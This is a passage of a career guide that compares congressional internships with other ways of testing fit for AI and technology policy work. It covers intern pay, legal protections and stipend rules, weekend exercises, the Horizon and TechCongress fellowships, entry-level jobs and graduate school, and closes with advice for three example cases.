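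Unpaid interns also have weaker legal protection than staff. The Congressional Accountability Act, which applies many employment laws to Congress, covers interns only in limited circumstances. The House ethics committee advises offices to have unpaid interns agree in writing that their service isn't House employment and that they will never claim payment for it. Interns are better protected against harassment. Scott and Alexander report that anti-harassment rules have covered congressional interns since 2019, and both chambers require interns to take anti-harassment training. But an intern who depends on a supervisor for a reference may be reluctant to complain.

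Being paid doesn't guarantee an intern the full benefits of a staff job either. Committee interns can qualify for federal health insurance and retirement benefits if the committee pays them from its own funds. Those paid from the separate intern allowance can't, even if they do the same work in the same office.

### What universities and outside stipends can fix

University programmes in Washington can remove some of these costs. A student on a "Semester in DC" programme would have paid tuition and rent that term anyway, so the internship may add little cost if the programme charges about the same as a semester on campus. Financial aid often continues too. A summer internship adds new costs and takes up the months when many students earn most of their money.

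Academic credit is less helpful in the summer, when a university may charge tuition for each credit. Congress doesn't require interns to receive credit, but some offices consider it when choosing interns, so a student could end up paying to do unpaid work. Some universities don't give credit for internships at all, and others require more hours than a short placement provides.

Universities and nonprofits can also pay congressional interns directly. A stipend of $6,000 would cover the hypothetical ten-week budget above, but it wouldn't replace the lost summer wages. The office must treat the student as an intern, not a "volunteer", because House rules bar volunteers from accepting money for their service from any source. Congressional rules also bar members and their staff from raising funds for a programme that places interns in their own offices.

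Ethics guidance also tells offices not to give sponsored interns duties that could benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly. For a student interested in AI, a university stipend is unlikely to cause much trouble, but one from an AI company or an advocacy group might lead a cautious office to keep the intern off AI bills. Before accepting the money, a student should ask both the sponsor and the office which subjects would be off limits.

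## What else can test fit, and when is it the better choice?

Horizon sorts fit tests by length into those that take hours to days, weeks to months, and months to years. A person can read a bill in a weekend, whereas an internship takes a summer, and a fellowship, job or graduate degree can take years. It makes sense to start with the shortest tests, because someone who hates reading legislation can find that out in a weekend. But short tests leave out much of the job, including deadlines, supervisors and difficult colleagues.

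The ratings below are rough judgments, and individual placements vary widely.

| Test | Cost | Likeness to the job | Feedback | Career capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a bill or watching a hearing | A weekend | Low | None, unless someone reads the result | Very little |
| Talking to practitioners | About an hour each | None, but covers many jobs | Little | A few contacts |
| Helping a researcher | A few hours a week | High for think tanks | Often detailed | A reference, perhaps a publication |
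| Part-time internship near home | 10 to 20 hours a week for a semester | Moderate | Varies | Moderate |
| Full-time internship in Washington | A summer, and often thousands of dollars | Moderate | Often too kind | High, especially for Congress |
| Policy fellowship | Three months to two years, usually paid | High | Regular | Very high |
| Entry-level job | A year or more, paid | Complete, for junior work | Regular | High |
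| Master's or law degree | One to three years, plus tuition | Low | Mostly grades | High for some jobs |

### Tests that take a weekend

One weekend exercise is to read a law or government paper that is central to a policy area and form an opinion on its strengths, its weaknesses and what should change. The European Union's AI Act runs to more than 100 pages, but the core is only 20 or 30. Someone interested in US policy could read a state AI law or a rule on chip exports instead. The quality of the opinion matters less than which parts held the reader's attention and whether they finished with questions they wanted to pursue. A person who keeps pursuing those questions may enjoy think tank research, while one who likes redrafting the clauses may prefer legislative work.

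Another exercise is to watch a committee debate, list the arguments on each side, and write the next speech. Congressional committees post videos of their hearings, so this costs nothing. It shows whether someone enjoys political argument, which matters more in Congress or advocacy than in research. A harder version is to write the speech for a member one disagrees with, because Hill staff write in their boss's voice and some people can't stand doing that.

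Feeling lost in these exercises is little evidence of poor fit for a beginner, because legislation is hard to read at first and hearings assume a lot of background knowledge. Feeling bored after the text has started to make sense is better evidence.

Neither exercise provides feedback, but a reader can turn their notes into a two-page memo and ask someone in the field to criticise it. The memo can later serve as a writing sample. Applying for fellowships is a similar test, since TechCongress asks for a technology policy memo and Horizon gives applicants a short paid work test. Someone who dreads writing the memo has learned that policy work may not suit them, even if they never apply. However, TechCongress doesn't give applicants individual feedback, so they learn little from a rejection.

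Conversations are the easiest way to compare institutions. Emmy Ly, a security engineer who became a communications intern at TechCongress in 2025, prepared for a move into policy by talking to Hill staff, think tank researchers and people at nonprofits. Almost everyone Ly contacted was happy to talk. Five conversations can cover five kinds of job, while a summer internship usually covers one office. But conversations can't show how it feels to do the work, so they are more useful for choosing an internship than for replacing one.

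### Part-time and local options

A student who interns for 15 hours a week during a semester can keep attending classes and perhaps keep a job. The internship also lasts longer than a summer one, which gives the student more time to recover from a bad first month. But part-time interns miss much of what happens in the office, and supervisors may not give them urgent work.

Members of Congress also take interns in their district and state offices. These interns mostly help constituents, answer calls and attend local events, so they learn whether they like dealing with the public and working for a politician. They see little of how staff negotiate a bill, so an internship like this is a weak test of fit for legislative work. But it costs little for someone who lives nearby, and it still puts a congressional office on their résumé. August may be a good month for it, because members often spend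 the recess at home.

Work in a state legislature is closer to legislative work in Washington. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, starting in January, so a spring intern may see a bill go from introduction to a final vote. State legislators often have few staff, so interns may get more responsibility. States also pass their own AI laws, so the subject matter can be directly relevant. Formal routes into state technology policy are growing, but unevenly. In October 2025, TechCongress (2025) brought together people from 13 states to plan how to add technology to fellowships in state legislatures. The Ford School's *MiST Fellowship*, at the University of Michigan, includes AI and deepfakes among its topics but lists no open round.

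For think tank work, helping a researcher is probably a better test than a congressional internship. A professor or think tank fellow may need someone to check sources, summarise bills or build a dataset for a few hours a week. The assistant finds out whether they can spend a whole month on one question, and gets comments on their work from a professional researcher. Informal collaboration is even easier to arrange, because nobody has to create a position. Two people can write a short policy brief together, or a newcomer can offer to comment on a draft, though they may not get a reply.

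Remote government internships are harder to rely on. For fall 2026, Go Government, a website run by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, advertised 10- to 12-week internships in federal and state agencies, with a stipend that varies by agency and between full-time and part-time interns. The programme offers fully virtual places and in-person ones around Washington, and accepts students from their second year onwards. For spring 2027, the intern's university provides the stipend, according to Go Government, so students need to check the terms each time.

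The Virtual Student Federal Service may no longer be an option. The State Department's *Student Programs Overview* (2025) described it as matching students with more than 60 federal agencies and US diplomatic posts, for which they worked from their own campuses. According to WGU's *Virtual Student Federal Service Internships*, students worked about ten hours a week from September to May, nearly as many hours in total as a full-time summer. There seems to be no public call for 2026–27, but also no notice that the programme has closed, so a student should ask the State Department before planning around it.

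Horizon prefers in-person work when people have the choice. Remote interns have fewer chances to meet people and can't easily watch how colleagues handle a crisis or an awkward meeting. Working remotely is less of a drawback for a research project, because a researcher's job may be mostly reading and writing alone.

### Fellowships are better tests, but harder to get

Horizon considers fellowships better tests of fit than internships, because the extra time and responsibility give fellows more practice at a permanent employee's work. In Congress, for example, TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* describes fellows researching policy, writing legislation, preparing hearings and building coalitions. They report to a senior member of staff, who can judge better than a staff assistant whether they could do the job.

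TechCongress also wants its fellowship to test fit. Aleena Khan, who helps run the programme, writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that it should let people "determine if policy is the right space for them." About a third of fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or other civil society groups, and a third return to industry in more policy-focused roles. These outcomes suggest fellows can use the year to choose among several careers, but don't show how many chose well.

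The table gives the terms for 2027, taken from TechCongress's pages, a job notice that America's Future published as *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellow* (2026), and Horizon's call for applicants, which Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

| Fellowship | Usual experience | Length | Pay, as an annual rate | Placement |
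|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Horizon fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |
| Horizon senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months | $190,000 or more | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |
| TechCongress fellow | 2 to 6 years | January to October | $78,000 | Congress |
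| TechCongress senior fellow | 8 years or more | January to December | $100,600 | Congress |

The salaries in Horizon's call are presumably annual rates, though Horizon doesn't specify this, so a junior fellow would earn about $39,000 in six months. Horizon adds $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for relocation. Some fellows can renew for a second term. TechCongress counts graduate study as experience but rejects new bachelor's graduates with no work experience. Applicants with seven years of experience can apply at both levels.

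Neither programme requires government experience. Horizon looks for knowledge of a technology, which can come from coursework or serious self-study. TechCongress wants people who understand technology well enough to explain it to non-specialists. It accepts US citizens and people eligible for DACA.

Both programmes train fellows before helping them find a host. Horizon's training runs from January to March and is remote and part-time, so fellows can do it alongside a job. They then spend April and May approaching organisations, and nearly all find a match. TechCongress fellows spend three weeks in training and about three more meeting congressional offices, and TechCongress says all of its fellows have found placements.

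The main difficulty with TechCongress is getting in. Its founder said in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*, an interview from 2024 or earlier, that it typically received 200 to 300 applications a cycle. It placed 15 fellows in January 2026, after advertising up to 20 places. If applications were still in the same range, about 5% to 8% of applicants got in. Horizon's call gives no acceptance rate. Other AI fellowships can be more competitive. The Federation of American Scientists chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants, according to a headline on its *Emerging Technology* page.

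A fellowship can still mislead people about fit. A TechCongress fellow arrives as the office's technology expert. A permanent legislative assistant may also have to cover farming, veterans and taxes, so a fellow who loves advising on AI could dislike that job.

Some fellowships are nearly as short as internships. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, offers the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, which pays $21,000 for three months in Washington and is open to anyone with the right to work in the US. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lets fellows work remotely after a two-week residency in Washington, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026). Both fellowships should test fit for research better than fit for government work.

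### Jobs and graduate school

An entry-level job is the most direct test because the person does the actual work, for pay, with colleagues who depend on them. After a year as a staff assistant, someone will have worked through both quiet and frantic weeks and will know how they feel once the novelty has gone. They may also have watched a bill fail after months of effort. Interns get little of this experience in ten weeks.

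The main problem with using a junior job to test fit is getting one, since congressional offices often want applicants to have interned first. Leaving a job also has more downsides than finishing an internship on schedule. And a junior job is an imperfect test of a senior one, because a poor receptionist can be a good policy adviser. Still, a graduate who receives a decent job offer has little reason to turn it down for another internship, unless it is at a much more suitable kind of institution.

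Graduate school is an expensive and rather poor test of fit. A master's student in public policy learns whether they enjoy seminars, statistics and long papers, which overlap with think tank research but much less with congressional work. Two years of tuition and lost wages can cost more than $100,000. The degree may be worth that as career capital, especially for jobs that require one, but students should usually test their interest in policy before they enrol. A funded place or a part-time degree alongside a policy job is much less risky.

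### An undergraduate with a free summer

An internship is attractive for a third-year student who can afford ten weeks in Washington and has no other strong plans, because they give up little and can't yet get most fellowships. If they enjoy the summer, they will have a credential for their first job search, and if they hate it, they can change direction before paying for graduate school.

A congressional internship could test the wrong job. A student who spends evenings reading technical papers and dislikes interruptions might learn more from a summer as a research assistant, and finish with a better writing sample. They may also be able to apply for a junior Horizon fellowship in their final year, since current students are eligible, but they can't count on winning one. For most students in this position, an internship is the better choice, provided they do the weekend exercises first and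 use them to choose between Congress and a think tank.

### An engineer with ten years' experience

An internship might appeal to an engineer who wants to see policy work soon. The 2027 rounds at Horizon and TechCongress have closed, and TechCongress won't open applications for January 2028 until summer 2027. In the meantime, a short placement could provide contacts and strengthen an application. Ly's internship led to conversations across the field, although Ly was a recent graduate with less to give up.

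The case against an internship is much stronger. An engineer earning $150,000 would lose about $29,000 in salary over ten weeks and might have to resign. They could also spend much of the internship on tasks that don't use their expertise. *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* from TechCongress instead offers a year of advising members of Congress and drafting legislation. At Horizon, the engineer would normally qualify as a fellow, earning $130,000, and could keep their current job during the training.

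While waiting to apply, the engineer can write policy memos in the evenings and ask staff to criticise them. Another option is Horizon's career accelerator, a virtual programme that runs from September to May. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) says the programme supports mid-career professionals who need money and connections for a transition of 3 to 12 months. An internship makes sense mainly if the engineer has already left their job or a particular office offers them unusually substantive work.

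### A student who must earn money or stay at home

An internship can still be worthwhile for students who support their families, or who can't move because they care for someone, if it is local, part-time or properly paid. A day or two a week in a district office would provide a congressional reference and leave time for a job. The agency internships that Go Government advertises come with a stipend, and a virtual one would remove the cost of moving, but the stipend may not replace the wages a student needs. Final-year students can also apply to Horizon's accelerator, which may fund a few months of an internship as a backup while they look for work.

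A badly paid summer in Washington is much harder to justify, since the student might have to take a second job or go into debt. They can keep a paid job at home and still learn a good deal about fit by trying the weekend exercises and helping a researcher for a few hours a week. A term-time internship at the state capitol or in a nearby district office can provide some of the contacts and credentials they would miss, and a paid fellowship or job after graduation can provide more.
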